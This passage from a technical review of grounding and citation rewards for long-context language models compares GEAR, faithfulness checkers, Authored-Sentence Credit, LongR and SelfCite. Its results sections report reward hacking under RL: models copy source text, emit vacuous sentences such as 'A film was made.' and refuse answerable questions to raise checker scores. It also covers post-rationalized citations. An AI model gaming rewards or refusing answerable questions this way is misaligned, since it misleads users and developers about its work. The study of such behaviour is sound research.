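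The QuALITY questions are the closest this experiment comes to testing a presence reward. Each is a multiple-choice question about one long article, and the dataset doesn't mark the evidence. With no gold passages to compare, the program gives full overlap for any recall span, so under the mask this is effectively a presence reward. The model scored 72.2 on these questions with the reward and 76.0 without it. The comparison isn't clean, because the run without the reward also lacked it on the other nine tasks, but there is no sign that rewarding the model for quoting any passage helped.

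### GEAR: models copy more as contexts grow

Some models copy heavily without any reward for it. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured this with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. If a model's reasoning $y$ has $m$ tokens, its overlap with a text $x$ is the share of its n-grams that also occur in $x$:

$$\text{Overlap}_n(y \,\|\, x) = \frac{\text{number of positions in } y \text{ where an n-gram from } x \text{ begins}}{m - n + 1}$$

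For example, "So cover the pan with a lid now" has eight words and therefore six runs of three words. Four of these are in the kitchen notice, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The measure needs no quotation marks or tags, because it covers everything the model writes while reasoning.

Fang and colleagues gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems whose numbers were scattered through long filler text. Every model copied more of the prompt into its reasoning as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of three-token runs copied from the prompt rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least. Much of the copied text was in long stretches. At 64,000 tokens, more than half of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came from the prompt.

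Responses with heavy copying were more often wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 55–64% of problems when less than 40% of its ten-token runs were copied. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and its reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The same pattern appeared among problems of equal difficulty. This doesn't prove that copying caused the errors, since a model may start copying after its reasoning has already gone wrong. In the Qwen models, many of the responses with the most copying ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

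What a model copied mattered as well as how much. DeepSeek-V3.2's correct responses overlapped more with the relevant numbers and less with the filler than its incorrect responses did. Fang and colleagues therefore designed a reward called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), which treats copying relevant text differently from copying filler.

### Choosing the evidence before the question

GEAR needs to know which parts of the context are evidence. For two of its three data sources this is easy, because a program writes both the text and the question and keeps track of which lines matter. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues reversed the usual order of annotation:

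1. A language model reads a document and rejects it if it is unsuitable for questions, as a product listing would be.
2. A program cuts the document into chunks of 1,024 characters and picks one to three of them at random. These become the evidence, and the rest of the document becomes the distractor text.
3. A language model sees only the chosen chunks and writes a question that they answer, along with a short answer and supporting quotations.
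4. The question is answered again from the chosen chunks alone. If the two answers differ, the pipeline discards the question.

This labels the evidence without anyone having to search a document for it. Fang and colleagues made 1,200 questions this way and added 2,000 from the two synthetic sources. Chen and colleagues also had a model write LongRLVR's questions, but their model had to list the chunks each answer needed, which leaves more room for error.

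The last step confirms that the chosen chunks are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A contract might state its termination date on page 2 and again on page 40. If the program picked page 40, a model that found the date on page 2 would count as copying from a distractor. Like LongRLVR's filter, the check also lets through questions that a model can answer from memory.

### Why rewarding the right evidence made things worse

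The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1 \cdot \text{Overlap}_3(y \,\|\, x_{\text{key}}) - 0.3 \cdot \text{Overlap}_3(y \,\|\, x_{\text{dist}})$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $x_{\text{key}}$ is the evidence and $x_{\text{dist}}$ is the distractor text. The last term ignores any run of three tokens that also occurs in the evidence. Fang and colleagues trained three models on contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares the rollouts within a group. They then tested them on five benchmarks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The average scores were:

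| Reward | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Correct answers only | 70.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Correct answers and overlap with evidence | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Full GEAR, with the distractor penalty | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

Adding a reward for overlap with the correct evidence lowered the 9B model's score by 8.3 points, removing most of the benefit of training. The two larger models lost only 2.2 and 2.4 points. Most of the 9B model's loss came from GraphWalks, a test of following paths through a graph described in text, where its score fell from 86.0 to 60.8. With both the overlap reward and the distractor penalty, all three models did better than with a reward for answers alone.

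The penalty doesn't work by itself either. In tests at up to 32,000 tokens, the 9B model averaged 78.5 when trained with the answer reward alone, 72.0 with the distractor penalty but no evidence reward, and 81.3 with full GEAR. Fang and colleagues suggest that a penalty with nothing to balance it discourages useful copying too.

On RULER, the evidence reward raised the share of copied text in the 35B model's reasoning only slightly, from 35.7% to 36.6%. But the reasoning doubled in length, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, so the amount copied also roughly doubled, from about 1,000 tokens to 2,100. Full GEAR cut the share to 27.0% and the length to 2,066 tokens, so the model copied about 560 tokens.

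Fang and colleagues' explanation is that without a penalty, nothing stops the model from copying irrelevant text as well. Under the formula, copying a passage can raise the expected reward even if it is probably irrelevant. Suppose the reasoning contains 1,000 runs of three tokens, of which 200 match the evidence and 200 match distractors, and the model could copy another passage of 100 runs. If the passage is evidence, the overlap with evidence rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and if it isn't, the overlap falls to 0.18. Without the penalty, copying therefore raises the expected reward whenever the passage has more than a 20% chance of being evidence. With the distractor penalty, the threshold is 65%.

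The evidence term also counts a copied sentence every time it appears, so a model can earn more by repeating the same evidence. Copying a distractor can earn some of the evidence reward too, because the runs are only three tokens long and many of them will occur in both the evidence and the distractors, especially in synthetic text built from templates.

A weight of 0.1 can still do harm, even though a correct answer is worth 1. When every rollout for a question is correct, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between their rewards, as it does with CARE's presence reward.

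The problem probably comes more from this way of measuring overlap than from rewarding the right evidence. When Gao and Marttinen rewarded models for selecting labelled passages, without a separate penalty for distractors, all nine benchmark scores rose slightly. Their models selected passages by number, so repeating a passage earned nothing, and each irrelevant passage selected lowered the F1 score. RecaLLM's cap and its penalty for too many spans provide similar protection. GEAR's evidence term has neither, so it depends on the distractor penalty to discourage indiscriminate copying.

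## Rewarding supported sentences, and the copying this produces

Presence and overlap rewards depend on matching words, so a model that reads a passage and explains it in different words earns nothing from them. A faithfulness reward allows paraphrase. It relies on a checker, a separate model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. The checker reads each sentence of the answer alongside the passages, and the reward is the share of sentences that it accepts:

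$$R = \frac{\text{number of sentences } y_i \text{ for which } g(y_i, P) \ge \kappa}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer, $P$ is the set of passages, and $g(y_i, P)$ is the checker's probability that the passages support sentence $y_i$. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from this reward, and set the threshold $\kappa$ to 0.5 in their experiments.

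The kitchen notice says to put a lid on a pan of burning oil and never to use water. A good checker accepts "Switch off the hob and put a lid on the pan", which fails a presence check, and rejects "Put water on burning oil", which passes one. It also accepts the notice's line "Clean the extractor hood every month", whatever the question was. The reward is cheap because it needs no evidence labels or reference answers, but it doesn't depend on whether the response answers the question.

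Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's statements less faithful to the text. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on questions with supporting passages. With an outcome reward, Qwen3-1.7B's answer score hardly changed, from 69.3 to 69.9, but the share of its answers that a judging model found faithful to the passages fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. With a larger method, in which a checker also scored each sentence of the reasoning, the answer score reached 73.7 and the share of faithful answers reached 91.5%.

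### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues use a string comparison to classify each sentence as copied or authored, meaning written in the model's own words. A program finds every run of at least five consecutive words in the sentence that also occurs in the passages. The sentence counts as copied if these runs cover at least half of it, and as authored otherwise.

Copied sentences seldom fail the check, because the passages contain them. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3.5-9B to questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the model's authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. Human labels in RAGTruth follow the same pattern, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

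The effect on the reward takes three lines of algebra:

1. Let an answer have $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts.
2. The checker then accepts $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$ sentences in total.
3. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences, gives

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

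As long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the model raises its expected reward whenever it copies a sentence instead of writing one. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, $s_a$ is 0.847 and $s_c$ is 0.958, so $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$. The average reward rises from 0.85 for an answer with no copied sentences to 0.90 for one that is half copied and 0.96 for one that is entirely copied, even though the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

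Even a difference of 0.11 can matter, because GRPO reinforces whichever rollouts score above their group's average. If the checker's verdicts on different sentences are independent, a four-sentence answer earns the full reward 51% of the time when the model writes every sentence itself and 84% when it copies them all.

The formula treats $s_a$ as fixed, so it doesn't account for the model raising its reward by writing less. An answer with two accepted sentences and one rejected sentence scores 0.67, and dropping the rejected sentence raises the score to 1. This improves the answer if the sentence was false, but the model has the same incentive to omit true statements that the checker might not accept.

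### Training on the reward, with and without penalties

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the results below, exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that occur in the response. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts when it sees only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives vacuous sentences as a share of the authored sentences that the checker accepts. All figures except the word counts are percentages:

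| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

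Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied words nearly doubled, and exact match fell by 18 points. By the end, 81% of the answers had no authored sentence.

After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote generic sentences, an even easier way to earn reward than copying. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

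GRPO usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The plain GRPO run left it out. Adding it kept copying at the original model's level, but refusals more than doubled, and answers became shorter and less informative. Such a penalty can't single out bad behaviour. In an idealised version of this training, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Pham and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$. At that weight, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, whether the extra 0.1 came from better reading or from copying. A heavier penalty weakens both incentives.

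The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the gap $s_c - s_a$ in the model's own samples, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copying a sentence would not be rewarded more than writing one. The model stopped copying but started refusing to answer. A typical refusal, "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question", repeats nothing from the passages and so incurs no penalty. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, because the average reward was 92.0 although the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Across all the models that Pham and colleagues trained with this penalty, 47% of the refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

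DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, instead of sampling new answers during training. Copying still rose when the better answer was the one with more supported sentences. Even when Pham and colleagues chose pairs whose two answers copied equally, copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9% of words. One likely reason is that checkers also favour near-copies. Among authored sentences that weren't vacuous, the checker accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages, compared with 74.8% of the third that least resembled one.

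### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- *Copying.* Runs of five or more words from the passages must cover less than half of the sentence.
- *Vacuity.* The checker must not accept the sentence when it sees only the question.
- *Support.* The checker must accept the sentence when it sees the passages.

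A sentence that fails any test earns zero. One that passes all three earns an amount that grows with the checker's confidence $p$:

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the credit is 0 at the threshold, 0.58 at a confidence of 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty.

ASC also changes how the advantage is calculated. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so whether a sentence is reinforced depends on the rest of the answer. Pham and colleagues calculated the effect on answers sampled before training. Excluding sentences with zero advantage, GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of the supported, informative sentences that a model wrote in its own words, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. ASC instead applies GRPO's formula to individual sentences. It pools the sentences from all the rollouts for a question, and a sentence's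 advantage is the number of standard deviations its credit is above or below the pool's average.

Suppose the model answers the question "What should you put on a pan of burning oil?" in two rollouts of two sentences each. The checker accepts both sentences in rollout A, which scores 1, and one of the two in rollout B, which scores 0.5:

| Rollout | Sentence | Result of the tests | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
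|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Turn off the heat, then cover the pan with a lid." | Copied | +1 | −0.58 |
| A | "Oil in a pan can burn." | Vacuous | +1 | −0.58 |
| B | "Use a lid, not water." | Passes | −1 | +1.73 |
| B | "Then call the fire brigade." | Unsupported | −1 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the remark that oil can burn and discourages the useful advice in rollout B, while ASC does the opposite. Pham and colleagues prove that, under ASC, a sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit.

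The example also shows that ASC trains the model not to write some sentences that are correct, complete and clear, such as "Turn off the heat, then cover the pan with a lid."

### Results of sentence-level credit

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on those two sets and on three others that played no part in training, which makes 20 combinations of model and test. Gemma-4-31B, a model that they didn't use in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. One of the rival methods, called the sentence reward here, also compares sentences with sentences but rewards any that the checker accepts, including copied and vacuous ones. These are the averages over the five tests for two of the models:

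| Model | Training | Errors in authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| | KL and copy penalties | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| | Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| | ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9 | 1.06 | 38.0 | 4.7 |
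| | GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5 | 1.10 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| | KL and copy penalties | 12.2 | 1.41 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| | Sentence reward | 10.7 | 1.04 | 42.6 | 4.0 |
| | ASC | 10.9 | 1.57 | 24.8 | 0.7 |

In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the error rate (by a median of 38%) and raised the number of supported authored sentences (by a median of 46%). Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its original level.

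On error rate alone, ASC isn't clearly the best method. The sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude any result in which a model took a "shortcut", meaning that copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or answers fell below 85% of their original length. Under that rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. If the rule allowed a rise of 10 points, that number would fall to 8, mostly because the sentence reward would no longer break the rule. The evidence for ASC is therefore stronger on the amount of supported text a model writes in its own words than on the error rate of that text.

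Removing parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B supports the same conclusion. Without the copy test, the average error rate fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.5%, but the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, and supported authored sentences fell from 3.0 to 2.6 per answer. The copy test therefore makes the model write more of its own text without making that text more reliable. The vacuity test did affect reliability on some benchmarks. Without it, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage for the whole answer raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks, and replacing the graded credit with a yes-or-no credit raised it on all five.

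Two other checkers, neither used in training, also rated a larger share of authored sentences as supported after ASC, one in all 20 combinations and the other in 19. For each of 250 questions, two human annotators labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after it, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's judgments for the same model and test give a reduction of 38%, so the automatic judge may overstate the gain.

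Readers may not notice much difference from the original model's answers. Gemma and a second judging model compared whole answers, with a tie counting as half a win. ASC's win rates against the original model were 51% and 49%, and the sentence reward's were 49.5% and 48%. The human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and called the rest ties.

### What the three tests let through

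A close paraphrase counts as authored. "Turn off the heat and cover the pan using a lid" differs from the notice in two words, but no run of five words matches, so its copied share drops from 100% to zero. A model could learn to copy sentences and replace every fifth word. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. However, they trained for only one pass over 3,689 questions, and a longer run would give the model more time to learn these substitutions.

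None of the three tests measures relevance. The sentence "The extractor hood needs cleaning once a month" would pass them all as an answer to the question about burning oil. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with ASC, gave the relevant tax rules in three sentences and then added a fourth about choosing between a lump sum and 30 annual payments. The fourth sentence earns credit because it is supported and in the model's own words, even though it has nothing to do with tax.

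Repeated sentences can also be rewarded, because the vacuity test compares a sentence with the question and not with the rest of the answer. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded reasoning steps that a checker accepted. Their models began writing correct steps that added nothing. To discourage this, they compared each accepted sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeded 0.9, they deducted an amount that grew each time the model repeated the point. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this deduction lowered the answer score only from 62.3 to 61.1, while removing a simpler penalty for repeated strings of words lowered it to 54.7.

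ASC also discourages refusals, including justified ones. The prompt told every model to say when the passages didn't contain the answer, but a sentence saying this earns no credit if the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported. The original models had declined 575 questions, and in 85% of those cases the passages did lack the answer. After ASC, the models answered most of these questions. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in their responses were unsupported, which suggests that they mostly wrote accurate statements about something else. In 181 comparisons on such questions, ASC's answer beat the original model's refusal only 32% of the time. A developer who needs a model to decline would have to reward refusal separately.

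Like the earlier rewards, these tests can't distinguish reading from recall. Pham and colleagues call a sentence "grounded" if it is authored, informative and supported, but the model could have written such a sentence from memory. Their paper's title correctly states that copying isn't grounding, but writing supported sentences isn't enough either.

### The case for copying

The same facts about copied text can instead be a reason to encourage copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared the answers of six models in RAGTruth, found that the models that copied more had fewer unsupported passages, and concluded that models should copy more. A copied sentence can't misstate its source through careless rewording, and a reader can find it in the source with a text search. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, also encourage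 copying to reduce hallucination, by intervening in the model's attention.

Long and colleagues began with three ways of prompting a model to copy. In the first, the model selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. The second adds linking sentences of at most 15 words. In the third, one model writes an answer, another criticises it, and they revise it until it contains enough copied text. These methods scored much higher for faithfulness than ordinary prompts. With DeepSeek-V3, the average score was 72 when the prompt told the model to rely strictly on the context, and 91 when the model selected and ordered sentences. But the scores came from checkers, and Pham and colleagues show that checkers favour copied text, so this comparison is weak evidence that the answers improved.

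Their training experiment avoids that problem because it uses reference answers. It needed only 365 questions:

1. A model answers each question six times, using the three copying methods and three ordinary prompts.
2. Filters remove answers that do badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. A judging model compares the remaining answers in pairs to find the best one.
4. If the question has a reference answer, the program appends it to the best copying response and appends wrong answers to the other copying responses.
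5. DPO trains the model to prefer the best response to the rest, which gives about five pairs per question.

The main test was FaithEval, in which passages contradict well-known facts and the correct answer is the one in the passage. Llama-3-8B scored 66.5% before this training and 92.8% after it. The best rival method reached 80.2% with 18,000 training examples. On the harder question sets with unaltered passages, average accuracy also rose, from 84.5% to 94.4%. Training on copied text can therefore make a model follow its context when that context contradicts its memory, an effect that Pham and colleagues' tests don't measure.

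Copying accounts for only part of the improvement. Long and colleagues took 241 of their 365 training questions from FaithEval itself, although they tested on the remaining 759. The appended answers also mattered, since without them accuracy on another set of altered passages often fell close to the untrained model's level. Replacing the copying responses with the best ordinary ones lowered accuracy too, which is the clearest evidence that copying contributed.

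More copying is not always better, even on this view. CoCoLex, a rival method that steers the model towards copying as it writes, took 99% of its words from the context, but only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses contained the reference answer. Long and colleagues call this blind copying. Their own model took 84% of its words from the context, and 37.2% of its responses contained the answer.

The benefit also depends on whether the text states the answer. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed about the evidence, Llama-3-8B answered 75.5% correctly before training, when it was prompted to rely on the context, and 86.9% after training. Where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues expected this, since an ambiguous text may contain no sentence that settles the question.

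### Which answers should quote

Whether copying is a fault depends on what the reader needs to do with the answer. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 people rate answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from plain search snippets, through answers made of quotations, to free summaries with citations. People took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrase than a quotation, and up to three times as long to verify the freest summaries. But they rated freer answers up to three times as useful as the snippets.

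Quotation works badly when no source states the conclusion. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer contained four accurate sentences about an Argentine director and a British one, but not the conclusion, "No". About half of the less useful quoted answers to multi-step questions had this fault. Quotation also fails when the source's wording doesn't suit the reader. An answer meant to explain to a third-grader how the Episcopal Church works quoted a sentence about its "bicameral General Convention".

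A few quotations misrepresented their sources. When asked about the right to property in India, the system quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right." The source was an exam question that listed this among several statements and asked which were correct. Worledge and colleagues found only 3 such cases among 1,383 citations in quoted answers. In answers that condensed and reworded their sources, 23 of 998 citations failed.

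Long and colleagues are therefore right about uses where the exact wording matters and the source states the answer directly, such as finding a clause in a contract, a dose in a clinical guideline or an instruction in a safety notice. Worledge and colleagues likewise recommend quotation for lawyers searching case documents and clinicians reading patient histories. Pham and colleagues are right about answers that must combine several passages, draw a conclusion or explain a technical text to a layperson. A patient who asks what a medical record means needs different words from those in the record, and a model that has learned only to copy can't supply them.

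When Pham and colleagues trained a model on a plain faithfulness reward alone, it copied text, but its exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6 because many of its answers no longer contained the requested information. This result counts against their suggestion that such a reward already suits applications that require verbatim quotation.

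## Rewards that measure whether the text made a difference

A reward can measure whether the text made a difference by changing a model's input and measuring how its output probabilities change. This requires no evidence labels and is more direct than a string comparison or a checker, neither of which can show whether the model would have written something else without the text.

A reward can measure whether the source text makes a quotation more predictable, or whether the quotation makes the model's answer more probable. Only the second concerns whether the answer depends on the evidence. Suppose a model says that Anthony Gordon plays for Barcelona and quotes his date of birth from his Wikipedia page. The page makes the quotation much more predictable, but the quotation doesn't make "Barcelona" more likely.

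### LongR: does the context predict the quotation?

The reward in *LongR*, a 2026 paper revised that October, measures how predictable a quotation is. As the model reasons, it quotes the document in square brackets. A second model, the verifier, then scores each quotation. The verifier is Qwen3-4B, with its weights frozen during training.

For a quotation $s$ of $T$ tokens, the verifier computes the average surprise per token:

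$$L(s \mid \cdot) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, \cdot)$$

It does this once with nothing else in view, which gives $L(s)$, and once with the question $x$ and the document $c$ in view, which gives $L(s \mid x, c)$. The reward is the share of the surprise that the question and document remove:

$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

A response earns the average of $r$ over its distinct quotations, or zero if it has none.

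In the paper's own example, a common-sense sentence scores 0.38 and a sentence containing a random identifier scores 0.91. These invented figures for the surprise would produce those scores:

| Quotation | $L(s)$ | $L(s \mid x,c)$ | Difference | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rare fact | 4.0 | 0.36 | 3.64 | 0.91 |

The typical probability of a token rises from about 2% to 70% for the rare fact, but only from 37% to 54% for the common sentence.

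The division by $L(s)$ keeps rare text from dominating the reward. Without it, the rare fact would earn almost ten times as much as the common sentence, and more than a correct answer, which is worth 2 in LongR's total reward. The paper tested this version, along with one that pays 1 whenever $r$ exceeds 0.5. The scores are percentages of correct answers on LongBench v2:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
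|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.64 | 25.65 |
| Answer and format only | 32.80 | 30.42 |
| With the difference, undivided | 32.41 | 31.61 |
| With 1 if $r$ is above 0.5 | 34.10 | 33.95 |
| With $r$ (LongR) | 36.23 | 35.44 |

The LongR reward adds 3.4 points for the larger model and 5.0 for the smaller one. An 8B model that had the same instructions to quote, but no reward for quoting, scored only 31.81, so the prompt doesn't explain the gain. Sampling noise doesn't explain it either, because repeating the LongR model's test with different random seeds gave scores from 35.79 to 37.77. But these tests all used one trained model, and training it again might give a different result.

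### Rare but irrelevant text

Any unusual sentence becomes more predictable once the verifier can see it, whether or not it is relevant to the question. The paper tested this weakness with documents containing two facts, each with a random identifier. In every example, the quotation of whichever fact the question asked about scored higher than the quotation of the other, even after the two facts swapped places.

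The question probably has this effect because without it the verifier can't predict which sentence the model will quote. The first words of a quotation are then hard to predict, even if the rest is easy to copy. A question about fact A makes the first words of the sentence about A easier to predict.

In a second test, relevant evidence also outscored every irrelevant sentence, by an average of 0.25 over sentences with rare names, 0.32 over numerical records and 0.40 over other facts specific to the document.

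These margins show that the reward ranks relevant text first but can still be high for irrelevant text. In a separate test, relevant evidence scored about 0.86. If that figure applied here too, an irrelevant sentence with a rare name would score about 0.61. Suppose four rollouts have equally good answers, but one quotes the evidence, one quotes the rare name and two quote nothing. GRPO's formula gives them advantages of +1.30, +0.64, −0.97 and −0.97, so training reinforces the irrelevant quotation. If the other three rollouts all quoted the evidence, the irrelevant quotation would score below the average and training would discourage it, whereas a presence reward would treat all four alike.

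Training with this reward didn't make the models quote indiscriminately. On a test that hides one fact in a long text, they quoted about as many irrelevant passages as models trained on answers alone, and their reasoning was about as long.

Even a perfect score for relevance would leave the second question open, because a model can recall "Barcelona" and then quote the right line.

### SelfCite: does the evidence make the answer more probable?

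Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measured how much a model's statement depends on the sentences it cites. Their model writes a statement and then the numbers of the supporting sentences. Let $r$ now stand for the statement, $C$ for the whole context and $E$ for the cited sentences. The score has two parts:

- *Probability drop.* The cited sentences are necessary if removing them makes the statement less likely: $\ln p(r \mid C) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$.
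- *Probability hold.* They are sufficient if the statement stays likely when they are the only context: $\ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C)$.

When the two parts are added, the term for the full context cancels:

$$\text{Reward} = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a model trained before Gordon's transfer gives the statement "Gordon plays for Barcelona" a probability of 0.01 from memory, 0.90 with the full context, and 0.95 with only a sentence about the transfer. Suppose it also gives "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" a probability of 0.90 from memory, and 0.95 whenever its context includes the article on Ledger.

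| Context | Cited | Probability with only $E$ | Probability without $E$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence reports the transfer | That sentence | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
| One sentence reports the transfer | Gordon's birthplace | 0.01 | 0.90 | −4.50 |
| Two sentences report the transfer | One of them | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two sentences report the transfer | Both | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
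| The article on Ledger | The article | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The article on Ledger | Another passage | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The evidence in the third row is redundant. Removing one report of the transfer changes nothing, because the model can still read the other. The probability hold still separates a good citation from a bad one, since citing the birthplace would again earn −4.50. But citing both reports earns far more than citing one, even though one is enough for a reader.

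This test also can't distinguish redundancy from memory. The reward is 0.05 in both the third and fifth rows, even though the model must have got Gordon's club from the text and already knew about Ledger.

To use the score for training, Chuang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. A model that already writes citations, LongCite-8B, answers a question about a long document.
2. For each statement it samples ten alternative citations, of which about five are distinct on average.
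3. The citation with the highest reward replaces the original.
4. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs less memory, trains the model to prefer the improved response to the original.

The main measure was a citation F1 score, which combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how many of them are relevant. It rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the model only reranked its citations, to 77.9 after training on 2,000 documents, and to 79.1 with both. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 64.1 to 66.6 when citations were reranked by the drop alone, to 67.0 by the hold alone, and to 68.8 by their sum.

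GPT-4o judged these citations on whether they supported the statements, so the results don't show directly that the model had relied on them. The method also doesn't make the answers themselves more grounded, because the preferred and rejected responses contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. Answer quality barely changed, rising from 69.6 to 69.8.

### Citations chosen after the answer

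A model may cite the document where it found a statement, or it may post-rationalize, picking a citation to fit an answer it already had. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al.), an early paper on this problem, calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval, and added them to other documents. When the model repeated one of these phrases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

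The last figure needs a comparison. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a 7B model, which cited such documents somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of cases. Without the added phrase, the rate was 100%, because the test selects documents that the model already cites. When they counted only citations attached to the same statement, 11–20% followed the added phrase.

They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from this model with rewards based mainly on correct answers. None attached its citations more faithfully than the original, although the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. One agent, R-Search, was slightly worse on web pages, where its citations followed the added words 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the original. These results are what one would expect from rewards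 that don't depend on the citation.

A moved citation doesn't settle where the answer came from, so in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted the original claim as drawn from the context if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

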